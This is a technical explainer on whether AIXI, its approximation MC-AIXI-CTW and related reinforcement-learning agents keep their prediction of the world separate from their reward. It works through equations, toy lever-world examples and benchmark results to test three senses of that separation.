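# Do AIXI approximations and model-based reinforcement learning keep prediction separate from reward?

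## AIXI's two parts and three tests of their separation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act from a numerical reward. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of such an agent. Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000 to describe how an agent with unlimited computing power would behave in a world it initially knows nothing about. One part of AIXI predicts what will happen, and another picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Philosophers and AI safety researchers often use this division to illustrate the claim that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently.

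No computer can run AIXI. The agents people build include MC-AIXI-CTW, a scaled-down 2010 approximation of AIXI, and MuZero and Dreamer, two families of neural-network agents that learn a model of their surroundings. Many other agents learn no such model and choose actions directly from the situation they are in. The *prediction-reward split* is the separation, inside an agent, of what it expects to happen from what it is trying to maximise. AIXI's definition includes this split, but it is far from obvious that the agents people build maintain it.

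### The agent loop

At each step, an agent performs an action, and its environment then sends back an observation and a reward. The AIXI literature calls the observation and reward together a *percept*. The record of all actions and percepts so far is the *history*, and a *policy* is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action. Practical systems rarely store the whole history. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual substitute, an internal state that the agent updates after each observation and passes to its policy.

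The agent aims to maximize its expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. A discount usually makes later rewards count for less. At a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later adds 0.729 to the return. A *value function* gives the expected return from a situation, or from an action in that situation, if the agent follows a given policy from then on. The best policy is the one with the highest value, and reinforcement learning algorithms differ mostly in how they look for it.

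### The AIXI equation

AIXI looks for it by brute force. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a formula for the action that AIXI takes at step $t$. Let $e_k$ be the percept at step $k$, made up of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Let $n$ be the last step that the agent looks ahead to, and let the subscript $1{:}n$ stand for all steps from 1 to $n$. The formula then reads

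$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_n} \sum_{e_n} \Bigl[\,\sum_{k=t}^{n} r_k\Bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:n})\,=\,e_{1:n}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over computer programs. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs whose output matches the history so far and then the particular future being considered. Each program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The total is the weight that AIXI gives to that future. This sum is AIXI's predictor. Ray Solomonoff published a method for forecasting sequences in 1964, and the predictor extends it to the case where the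 agent's actions influence the sequence.

Everything to the left of that sum is for choosing an action. The square bracket adds up the rewards from step $t$ to step $n$. Each sum over an $e$ averages over the percepts that could come next, and each max picks the best action at that point. The averaging and maximizing have to alternate because the agent can use the percept from step $t$ to choose its action at step $t+1$. This procedure is called expectimax. Veness and colleagues call it "planning" and call the mixture of programs "learning".

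A toy world shows both at work. From the start, going left leads to a room with a lever, and going right pays 0.5. The agent has not yet pulled the lever, and only two programs match its history. One is 100 bits long, and in its version of the world the lever pays 1. The other is 102 bits long, and its lever pays 0. Their weights stand at 4 to 1, so the predictor gives a payment a probability of 0.8. Averaging gives 0.8 for left and 0.5 for right, and maximising picks left. If the lever then pays 0, the shorter program no longer matches the history and drops out of the sum. The expected reward for left falls to 0, and from then on AIXI goes right. (The real mixture contains infinitely many programs and would usually shift less abruptly.)

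Veness and colleagues adapt a proof of Hutter's to bound the predictor's total error in any computable environment $\mu$. The expected squared gap between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over every step of the agent's life, is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 693, however long the agent lives. The bound holds for every sequence of actions, but it covers only predictions along the sequence the agent actually takes.

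AIXI is not a usable algorithm. Its mixture is incomputable, and even with a computable predictor in its place, the search grows exponentially with the length of the lookahead. With two actions and four possible percepts, a ten-step lookahead has $8^{10}$ branches, more than a billion. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still describes practical, scalable algorithms as elusive and treats AIXI as a theoretical upper limit.

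### The predictor forecasts reward too

AIXI's predictor forecasts rewards as well as observations, although a common simplification has it forecasting a neutral world to which someone then attaches a goal. In the equation, the reward $r$ sits in the percept beside the observation $o$, and a program stays in the sum only if it prints both correctly. Genewein and colleagues likewise describe an AIXI environment as a combination of dynamics (how the world changes and what the agent perceives of it) and a reward function, with the agent initially uncertain about both. The rule that sums the rewards and maximises the total is the part that is separate from the predictor.

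That rule is the same for every task AIXI could face. AIXI has to learn through its predictor whatever distinguishes one task from another, such as whether pulling levers or winning at chess earns reward. Suppose someone rewires the toy world so that the right-hand side gives a reward of 1 and the lever gives none. AIXI would keep predicting the old rewards until new percepts contradicted them. So if "goal" means what the agent earns reward for, much of AIXI's goal is in its predictor.

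Other formalisms put the reward elsewhere. In Murphy's picture of the loop, the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. A designer can edit that goal directly, and the agent doesn't have to learn of the change from evidence.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, move AIXI in this direction. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to every possible history. Percepts may then consist of observations alone. The value of a policy $\pi$ becomes the expected utility of the histories it leads to,

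$$V^{\pi}_{\xi,u} = \int u \; dP_{\xi^{\pi}}$$

where $\xi$ is the universal mixture and $P_{\xi^{\pi}}$ is the probability distribution over histories that results when $\pi$ acts in it. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value, as before. The discounted return is one choice of $u$ among many. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which explore out of an intrinsic desire for surprise, are another. Wyeth and Hutter give AI alignment as one of their reasons, since designers may want a utility function that is modular and that users can specify.

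The swap requires a continuous utility function, which roughly means that a long enough stretch of history determines the utility as closely as one likes. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the problem with a discontinuous one using an agent that earns $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$, with no discount for delay. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, acting at step 100 earns 0.99, and never acting earns nothing. Acting one step later always earns more, so no policy is best.

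The predictor creates a subtler difficulty, because some programs in the mixture stop printing after a while. In ordinary AIXI the reward sum then stops, as if the agent had died with whatever it had collected. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which one action safely gives a reward of 1 and another gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction half the time. If the weight on rewards halves at each step, always playing safe is worth 1 and always gambling is worth 2/3. A general utility function has no such default, so the gap in prediction leaves the designer with a decision about values. The designer must either assign utilities to histories that break off or treat the missing probability as ignorance, which in the version Wyeth and Hutter study means assuming the worst continuation.

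### Why AIXI serves as a picture of orthogonality

Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. This is the thesis that an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake.

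AIXI's equation seems to express this thesis. The mixture and the search provide the skill, the bracket of rewards (or $u$) defines the goal, and someone can rewrite the bracket without changing any other symbol. Armstrong bases part of an argument for the thesis on this feature in *General Purpose Intelligence*.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis acknowledge a limit to this picture. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky reads the thesis as claiming that, for a given goal, at least one possible capable agent pursues it. He accepts that some designs cannot take every goal, and gives the example of AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI. AIXI-tl can pursue only direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to rework into an agent whose goal is to make large diamonds in the outside world. The same limit seems to apply to the utility-based version of AIXI,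 whose $u$ is still a function of actions and percepts.

### Three tests

When someone claims that an agent keeps prediction and reward separate, the claim can mean several things, and each calls for different evidence.

An agent has *separate parts* if different, identifiable components compute its predictions and its objective. Reading the design is usually enough to check this. An agent has *separate training* if the reward does not affect what its predictive component learns. It has a *replaceable reward* if someone can replace its reward and it then acts well under the new one without new experience of the world.

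An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an engineer builds an agent for the lever world with two separate parts, a *world model*, which predicts what follows from each action, and a *planner*, which uses the model to compare courses of action before acting. The engineer trains the model only to forecast payments. The model doesn't represent the blue colour of the lever room's walls, because colour never helped to forecast a payment. If the new reward is for facing a blue wall, the planner can't use the model to work out which actions would earn it.

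Separate training does not guarantee a replaceable reward either. Suppose the model learns every visible detail from data that the agent collects by wandering at random, but the agent stops wandering before it reaches the lever room. Reward played no role in what the model learned, yet the agent cannot act well on any new reward inside that room.

A system's reward can also be replaceable when prediction and reward are not separate in other respects. An engineer could train a single network on thousands of goals, with the observation and the goal as inputs and the action as the output. The network may do well immediately on a new goal of a familiar kind, although nobody can identify separate components for prediction and evaluation. The reward can also remain replaceable after reward-driven training if the world is small enough. An agent that seeks only reward will still try both sides of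 the lever world, and if its model records everything it observes, it will end up with a complete map, which is less likely in a larger world.

### Two routes from reward to model

Separate training can fail in two ways, which need different remedies. One is through the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. If the loss includes errors in predicting reward, a network with limited capacity will tend to keep information that helps predict reward and discard the rest, as with the blue walls. How much it discards depends on how heavily the designer weights reward errors relative to observation errors.

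AIXI has no limited capacity and no loss in this sense, but reward still affects what it learns, because AIXI treats reward as evidence, just as it treats observations. If a program outputs the wrong reward, AIXI removes it from the mixture, along with its predictions of future observations. The size of the error doesn't matter, and a program is removed whether it mispredicts a reward of 100, a reward of 1, or the colour of a wall.

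Reward can also influence the model through the data it learns from. Even if the loss ignores reward, a model learns only from what the agent encounters, and a reward-maximising agent goes where it expects reward. This applies fully to AIXI. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI has no separate drive to explore. It gathers information when it expects the information to raise later reward, and it stops when it is certain enough. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, as a result, AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but in general not the value of those it never takes.

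Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI's pursuit of reward can keep it from discovering that a belief is badly wrong. The weights in the mixture depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a mixture that gives a very high initial probability to "hell", meaning a reward of 0 forever, after any departure from that policy. They call this a dogmatic prior. As long as the policy's expected future reward does not fall too close to zero, AIXI follows the policy and never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. One remedy they mention is an extra exploration component similar to that of knowledge-seeking agents, which amounts to changing the agent's goal in order to correct its beliefs.

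AIXI therefore has separate parts but not separate training. Whether it passes the remaining test depends on how the new reward arrives. Ordinary AIXI receives reward as part of its percept, so it must learn about a new reward signal from new experience, and it fails. The utility-based version can take a new $u$ at any moment and plan for it immediately, but its mixture has learned only from what the agent observed while pursuing the old goal.

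### Planners and Q-learners

Most practical agents are either *model-based* or *model-free*. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) distinguishes them by how they use their samples of experience. A model-based agent uses them to build a model of transitions and rewards, while a model-free agent uses them to find a policy without building a model first. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes them by what the algorithm estimates. A model-based algorithm estimates the transition function (which situation follows from which action) and the reward function. A model-free one estimates only an action-value function $Q$, the expected return from each action in each situation. That work puts algorithms that learn a policy directly in a third category, whereas *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) counts them as model-free.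 The wider usage is more convenient because agents that learn $Q$ and agents that learn a policy directly both lack an explicit model to consult.

The lever world makes the difference concrete. Suppose now that the lever has paid 1 for a long time, and ignore discounting. A planner has stored three facts: left leads to the room, the lever pays 1, and right pays 0.5. A Q-learner, the standard example of a model-free agent, has stored three values: 1 for going left, 0.5 for going right, and 1 for pulling the lever. After each action $a$ in a situation $s$, which brings a reward $r$ and a new situation $s'$, it revises one of its values by the rule

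$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, here 0.1. In words, the value moves a tenth of the way towards the reward just received plus the best value available from the new situation.

An experimenter now places each agent directly in the room, where the lever no longer gives reward, until its estimate for the lever is almost 0. Both agents then return to the start. The planner works out that left leads to the room and that the room is worth nothing, so it goes right on its first attempt. The Q-learner goes left. It has learned that the lever is worthless, but its value for going left is still 1, because the rule revises that value only when the agent goes left. Each trip multiplies the value by 0.9, so it is 0.531 after six trips, still above the 0.5 for going right, and 0.478 after seven. The Q-learner then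 switches to going right, having missed out on 3.5 in reward.

The long stay in the room makes the comparison fair because both agents leave with the same estimate for the lever. If they had pulled the lever only once beforehand, both would be slow to switch. A planner that revised its reward estimates at the same rate of 0.1 would make six more trips to the left before switching, and the Q-learner would make sixteen, because its value for going left would be updated toward a lever value that was itself still falling.

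The planner would make the same immediate switch without any experience in the room if the experimenter changed the lever's reward from 1 to 0 in its table. Setting the Q-learner's value for pulling the lever to 0 does not change its choice at the start. The 1 beside "left" in the Q-learner's table combines two facts, that left leads to the lever and that the lever gives reward, and nothing in the table records them separately.

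Many model-free agents are an intermediate case because they keep a replay buffer, a store of past observations, actions and rewards from which they continue to learn. If the experimenter changed the old lever rewards in the buffer to 0 and trained the Q-learner on it again, the value of going left would fall without any new trips. But the stored transitions, which record where each action led, would then be serving as a crude world model.

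## MC-AIXI-CTW: the context-tree approximation of AIXI

In 2010 Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Marcus Hutter, William Uther and David Silver built the first practical agent that follows AIXI's equation closely. They replaced each half of AIXI with an algorithm that a computer can run. Context tree weighting (CTW), a method for predicting sequences of bits, replaced the mixture of all programs, and a Monte Carlo search, which samples possible futures at random, replaced the exhaustive lookahead. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, ran on a workstation and learned small games and mazes without being given their rules. Because it has a counterpart for each half of AIXI, it is a good test of whether the split between prediction and reward remains when computing power is finite.

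### Predicting the next bit

The agent stores its history as a string of bits. In the Tiger task, for example, each step adds two bits for the action, two for the observation and seven for the reward. The agent predicts each percept, meaning the observation and reward together, one bit at a time.

The basic tool is the KT estimator, which Krichevsky and Trofimov published in 1981. If a sequence so far contains $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is a 1 is

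$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

With no data the estimate is 1/2. It is 3/4 after a single 1, and 0.95 after nine 1s and no 0s.

A *prediction suffix tree* keeps separate counts for different recent histories, or contexts, rather than one count for the whole history, because what comes next usually depends on what has just happened. A small tree might keep one count for when the last bit was 1 and two for when it was 0, one for each value of the bit before that. The agent doesn't know in advance which tree suits its environment. There are 26 candidate trees that look back at most three bits and 458,330 that look back at most five.

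CTW averages the predictions of all these trees without going through them one by one. It keeps a single full tree with counts for every context up to a maximum depth $D$. For each context $n$, let $\mathrm{KT}_n$ be the probability that the KT estimator gives to the whole sequence of bits that have followed $n$ so far. Let $n0$ and $n1$ be the two contexts that extend $n$ one bit further into the past. CTW then computes

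$$P_n = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n + \tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

At each node $n$ shallower than the maximum depth $D$, context tree weighting computes $P_n$ by averaging two terms. The first, $\mathrm{KT}_n$, is for the case where $n$ is all the context the prediction needs, and the second is for the case where the earlier bit matters too. At depth $D$, $P_n = \mathrm{KT}_n$. The value at the root is the weighted average over every prediction suffix tree, and larger trees start with less weight. A new bit changes the counts along only one path, so update time grows in proportion to $D$.

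Suppose CTW uses only the previous bit as context, and the sequence so far is an initial 0 followed by 10101010. A tree that ignores context gives the bits after the initial 0 a probability of 0.00107. A tree with separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1 gives them a probability of 0.0748, which is 70 times as high. The tree without context predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability 0.5, and the other tree predicts it with probability 0.9. CTW averages these predictions with weights of 1 to 70, which gives 0.894.

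### One tree for each bit of the percept

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier version of the agent, in which a single context tree predicts all the percept bits. The later, factored version gives each percept bit its own tree. In the Cheese Maze task, an observation takes four bits and a reward takes five, so the agent has nine trees, five of which predict only reward. The tree for a later bit can also use the earlier bits of the same percept, so if the observation comes first, the reward predictions can depend on it.

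The agent adds its actions to the history but never updates the trees' counts on them. The trees therefore use actions as context for predicting percepts and do not predict what the agent will do.

Each observation tree has past rewards among its context bits, and each reward tree has past observations, so the two sets of trees don't cleanly separate a world model from a record of the goal. Observation and reward bits also share a context of limited length. In Tiger, the context is 96 bits deep and each step takes eleven bits, seven of them for reward, so the context covers fewer than nine steps. A more compact encoding of the same rewards would fit more steps into every tree's context.

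### Planning with sampled futures

The planner, ρUCT, extends a search method from game-playing programs to environments that the agent has to learn. For each decision, it simulates hundreds or thousands of futures and stores the results in a search tree, separate from the context trees. The branches of the search tree alternate between actions and percepts, as the maxima and sums do in AIXI's equation.

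A simulation starts from the agent's real history $h$. The planner first tries any action it has not yet tried at that point. Once it has tried them all, it picks the action $a$ with the highest score

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

where $\hat V(ha)$ is the average return that action $a$ has brought in earlier simulations, $m$ is the number of steps left to look ahead, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest possible rewards. $T$ counts visits, and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the planner has seldom tried.

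The planner then samples a percept from the context trees, bit by bit, and decodes the reward bits into a number. It repeats these steps until it leaves the search tree built so far, then picks random actions until it reaches the horizon. It adds up the decoded rewards and updates the average return at every point along the path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return.

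During a simulation, the context trees update on each sampled percept as though it were real, and the agent reverses these updates afterward. The updates let the planner account for the value of information. In Tiger, one of two doors hides gold, which gives a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, which gives −100. Listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at random gives an average reward of −45. Opening the door that one report indicates is safe gives −6.5 on average, and opening it after two reports that agree gives about 6.7. A planner that ignored how simulated reports change its later predictions would assign no benefit to listening.

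### What the approximation changed

MC-AIXI-CTW keeps the alternating maxima and sums of AIXI's equation and its bracket of rewards. Only the last sum, the predictor, is different. Veness and colleagues write AIXI's predictor in an equivalent form, as a mixture over environments $\rho$ that assign probabilities to percepts, each weighted by the length $K(\rho)$ of its shortest program:

$$\sum_{\rho} 2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

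In MC-AIXI-CTW the corresponding sum is

$$\sum_{M} 2^{-\Gamma(M)}\,\Pr(e_{1:n}\mid M, a_{1:n})$$

Here $M$ is a set of prediction suffix trees, one for each percept bit, and $\Gamma(M)$ is the number of bits needed to encode their structure. Both mixtures favour simple hypotheses. But the narrower class is a severe restriction, and Veness and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

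The remaining approximations concern how the agent searches for the best action. AIXI can plan to the end of its life, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW looks 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the task, and samples possible futures instead of enumerating them. Because a short lookahead misses the long-term benefits of exploring, Veness and colleagues made the agent take random actions during training, with a probability that shrank over time.

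MC-AIXI-CTW connects its predictor and planner in the same way as AIXI. The planner proposes actions, the context trees return percepts, and a fixed rule adds up the rewards in those percepts. The context trees are therefore separate from the planner in the same sense that AIXI's predictor is. The trees that predict rewards are part of the predictor.

U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum developed in the 1990s, also sorts histories with a suffix tree. It splits a context when the split would help it predict future reward, so the distinctions in its model depend on reward. CTW, by contrast, adds context wherever this helps predict the next bit, whether that bit belongs to a reward or an observation. Veness and colleagues describe their agent's value estimation as decoupled from its context estimation.

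### A value bound for every policy

Veness and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent's value estimates can be from the truth. Let $v_t(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy $\pi$ at step $t$ and $\hat v_t(\pi)$ the value that the context trees imply. If a set of prediction suffix trees $M_1,\dots,M_k$ of limited depth can describe the environment exactly, then for every policy $\pi$

$$\sum_{t=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat v_t(\pi)-v_t(\pi))^2\bigr] \le 2H^3 r_{\max}^2\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Gamma(M_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}L_i\,\gamma\!\left(\tfrac{b}{L_i}\right)\Bigr]$$

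where $b$ is the length of the agent's life, $H$ is the longest lookahead, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $L_i$ is the number of contexts in tree $M_i$. The function $\gamma(z)$ equals $\tfrac12\log z+1$ when $z$ is at least 1, and $z$ when it is smaller. The right-hand side grows only logarithmically with $b$, so the average error per step shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. For example, an agent might look ten steps ahead for rewards of at most 1, in a world that two trees can describe, one with a single context and the other with 20. With base-2 logarithms, the bound on the average squared error is about 59 after 5,000 steps, which is hardly informative because the error cannot exceed 100 anyway. After a million steps, the bound is about 0.45.

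The proof uses rewards only through their maximum size, so the same bound holds for any other reward of limited size that the planner computes from the history. This is a point in favour of a replaceable reward. However, like the bound on AIXI's predictor, the bound covers only the history that $\pi$ itself generates, so it does not guarantee an agent's estimates for a policy it has not followed. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), which also combines approximate universal prediction with planning, explicitly assumes coverage for its guarantees. Coverage generally means that the data include the situations that matter for the policy being evaluated.

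A separate theorem concerns whether the agent eventually acts as well as possible in environments where no mistake is permanent. It assumes a countable set of candidate models, but the KT estimators in CTW amount to an uncountable set, so Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "isn't completely rigorous". They suggest that a fine-grained countable mixture would behave almost identically. The theorem also assumes that the agent plans to the end of its life, which MC-AIXI-CTW does not do.

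### Nine test tasks

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks. In the 1d-maze and the 4×4 grid, the agent looks for a rewarding cell, but its observation never changes. In the Cheese Maze, a mouse sees only the walls around it. In Extended Tiger, which adds a chair to the Tiger task, the agent can hear the tiger only while seated and open a door only while standing. The agent also plays noughts and crosses against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against a slightly biased opponent, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. The largest task is a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings.

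The table gives the size of each percept and the resources that the agent needed for optimal or near-optimal play.

| Task | Observation bits | Reward bits | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Cheese Maze | 4 | 5 | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 2 | 7 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 3 | 8 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
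| 4×4 grid | 1 | 1 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 18 | 3 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 2 | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 4 | 3 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

In Pacman, which has no known optimum, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues also compared the agent with U-Tree and Active-LZ, another learner that builds a model from its history. On the other eight tasks, the agent matched or beat both wherever the researchers could run them.

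Veness and colleagues also kept the context trees but replaced ρUCT with a simpler planner, which averages random futures for each possible first action and builds no search tree. On six of the eight tasks the average reward changed by 0.03 or less. It fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors, and from 3.97 to −0.97 in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order. The same predictor thus worked with either planner, though the simpler one did badly where the task called for a longer plan. Both planners were used to maximize the same reward, so the comparison does not show that prediction is separate from reward.

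### The 1d-maze

The 1d-maze is the hardest case in which to find a world model without reward in it. The agent moves left or right along a row of four cells. It starts in a random cell other than the third and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the third cell and 0 otherwise. Moving into an end wall has no effect. The observation and the reward are one bit each, so the agent has two context trees. The observation bit never changes.

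The observation tree can learn only that its bit is constant, which leaves everything else about the maze to the reward tree. Under the rules just given, the last two moves and the last two rewards are enough to locate the agent:

- If the last reward was 1, the agent is in the third cell.
- If the reward before that was 1, the agent has since moved left into the second cell or right into the fourth.
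- If neither step paid, a final move to the left means the first cell, a left followed by a right means the second, and two moves to the right mean the fourth.

The agent does not store these deductions as facts about cells. It stores counts of how often a reward of 1 followed each pattern of moves and rewards, and those counts are enough for it to act well. The best policy steps out of the third cell and straight back in, which earns 0.5 per step, and the agent's measured average was 0.50. (If the maze instead moves the agent to a random other cell as soon as it collects a reward, the best average is still 0.5, because finding the third cell again takes two steps on average.)

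Suppose someone deletes the reward tree to keep the agent's knowledge and discard its goal. The remaining tree predicts a constant bit, and it would make the same prediction in a row of forty cells or with no maze at all. MC-AIXI-CTW has to learn the maze's layout, and the reward bits, which also define its objective, are the only percepts that carry any information about that layout. An agent that already knew the layout could locate itself from its own actions, since enough moves to the left always end at the left wall.

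In the Cheese Maze, by contrast, the four observation trees would still contain much of what the agent had learned about how the corridors connect if the five reward trees were deleted. The maze has eleven cells, and the mouse's four observation bits record which neighbouring cells are walls. Some cells look alike, but one pattern occurs only in the middle of the top corridor. The observation trees would predict somewhat less well if past rewards were also removed from their contexts. In Pacman, deleting the reward trees would leave sixteen observation trees, which predict walls, food and ghosts.

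### What the reward changes in the trees

MC-AIXI-CTW trains its context trees separately from the planner's objective, but not from the reward signal in the percepts. The objective has no direct effect on the trees, so two agents with identical histories would have identical trees even if one planner maximised reward and the other minimised it. The reward signal does affect the trees, because they predict its bits and also use them as context for prediction. They treat these bits like any others. Each tree counts the values of its own bit, and the update isn't weighted by the size of the reward.

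The planner's objective still affects the trees indirectly, because it influences where the agent goes. Random actions during training weaken this effect by an amount that depends on the task. In the 1d-maze, the probability of a random action starts at about 0.9 and falls by 1% at each step, giving roughly 90 random actions in 5,000 training steps. In the Cheese Maze, the probability falls by only 0.01% at each step, so about 2,200 of the 2,500 training steps were random. The Cheese Maze trees were therefore trained mostly on actions chosen without regard to reward, while the 1d-maze trees were trained mostly on actions chosen to obtain it. AIXI takes no such random actions, so in this respect the approximation comes closer than AIXI to training prediction separately from reward.

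### New goals the planner can pursue

A programmer can give MC-AIXI-CTW a new objective by having the planner sum some other function of the simulated history instead of the decoded reward $r$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to match that function's range. The context trees could stay unchanged and would still predict the old reward bits, which would now serve as another sensor reading.

The simplest new objective is the negated reward. In the 1d-maze, an agent with this objective should keep moving left. It may pass through the third cell once, but after that it pushes against the left wall and receives no reward. The reward tree already contains the counts needed to predict this, although the trained agent spent most of its time next to the third cell and reached the left wall mainly through random actions. In the Cheese Maze, a programmer could reward the mouse for the wall pattern that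 marks the middle of the top corridor, and the planner could immediately start searching for a route there.

Other goals cannot be rewarded directly because nothing in the history corresponds to them. Pacman's sixteen observation bits encode walls, visible ghosts, the smell and sight of food, and whether a power pill is active, but no bit records that the agent has eaten a ghost. A programmer could reward only a substitute, such as a ghost disappearing from view while a power pill is active, and the agent could earn that reward by turning a corner. The agent's position in the 1d-maze is an intermediate case. A programmer could write a function that works out the agent's cell from its recent moves and rewards, but would have to build a map of the maze into the function.

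Changing the goal by changing the environment's rewards is much slower. If a context has led to a reward of 1 a thousand times and the reward then stops, a single KT estimator needs another thousand visits before its estimate falls to 0.5. The full mixture can adapt sooner, because the unexpected zeros become part of the context, and the resulting contexts have fewer old counts.

Programmers can therefore replace MC-AIXI-CTW's reward with any goal they can define on the agent's history, as long as the goal concerns situations the agent has explored well enough. This follows from the algorithm, but Veness and colleagues did not test it by changing the objective of a trained agent.

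### Later approximations select for reward

Later approximations of AIXI can handle richer environments, partly by using reward to choose what the model represents. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) keeps context trees and ρUCT, but its trees use yes-or-no features of the history, such as whether the infection rate in a group is above some level, instead of the most recent bits. There can be over a thousand candidate features, so the agent first has to choose among them.

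An earlier criterion for this choice added the number of bits needed to encode the sequence of states to the number needed to encode the rewards. Yang-Zhao and colleagues give an example of how it can fail. An observation changes with probability 0.1 at each step, and a reward of 1 is possible only when it changes. A feature that tracks the changes reduces the bits needed to encode the rewards from 0.08 to 0.047 per step, but it adds 0.47 bits per step for encoding the states. A model with no features therefore scores better. Yang-Zhao and colleagues solve the problem by leaving out the bits for the states, "to focus purely on reward predictability".

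Their main experiment has the agent control a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people by vaccinating and quarantining them. The reward penalises positive tests and the cost of the agent's actions. When positive tests had a weight of 10, the selection procedure kept 34 of 1,489 features, 17 of which recorded how often the agent had recently taken particular actions. With a weight of 1 and equally effective vaccines, it kept 29, including 9 that recorded recent actions. The procedure is partly random, and the data came from agents that behaved differently, so the new weight may not explain the whole difference. Still, the procedure is designed to keep features that predict reward. The planner could still use a new objective, but the trees could no longer forecast anything that depended on the discarded features. The accompanying convergence theorem also covers only reward prediction.

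Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, went further by weighting each model only by how well it has predicted reward. Their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, receives new candidate models from a human operator while it runs, and uses these weights to average the action values that the models imply. At a learning rate of 1, if one model gives each actual reward a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the first model's weight relative to the second grows about 58-fold in ten steps, even if the second predicts everything else perfectly. Yang-Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage because it avoids "objective mismatch", the problem that a model can predict the world accurately overall and still be little help in earning reward.

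## AIXI variants that predict returns, actions or provable values

Like AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW and its successors predict percepts and use the predictions to compare actions. Universal agents do not have to work this way. Hutter's AIXItl runs programs that estimate their own value and follows the one with the highest provable estimate. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, as AIXI does. AIQI, the most recent of these agents, predicts returns and has no explicit model of the environment.

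Adding a light switch to the left room of the lever world shows how each agent responds to a new reward. An agent in that room can either pull the lever or press the switch, which turns on a light. The old reward is 1 for pulling the lever, 0.5 for going right and 0 for turning on the light. The new reward is 1 for turning on the light, 0.5 for going right and 0 for pulling the lever. Suppose each agent has long experience of the old reward and has pressed the switch a few times by chance. Given the new reward, the utility-based version of AIXI would go left and press the switch on its first attempt, because it predicts the light and plans both moves together.

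### AIXItl: programs with proved claims

Hutter first described AIXItl in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It is the computable relative of AIXI that Yudkowsky cites as a design that cannot take every goal. Hutter also worked out and rejected the obvious way to make AIXI computable, which is to keep its mixture and planner but limit the mixture to programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. The planner still has to go through every possible future, so the agent is only guaranteed to outperform other exhaustive planners. Hutter later pointed out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that an exhaustive searcher with a reasonable time limit plays chess very poorly.

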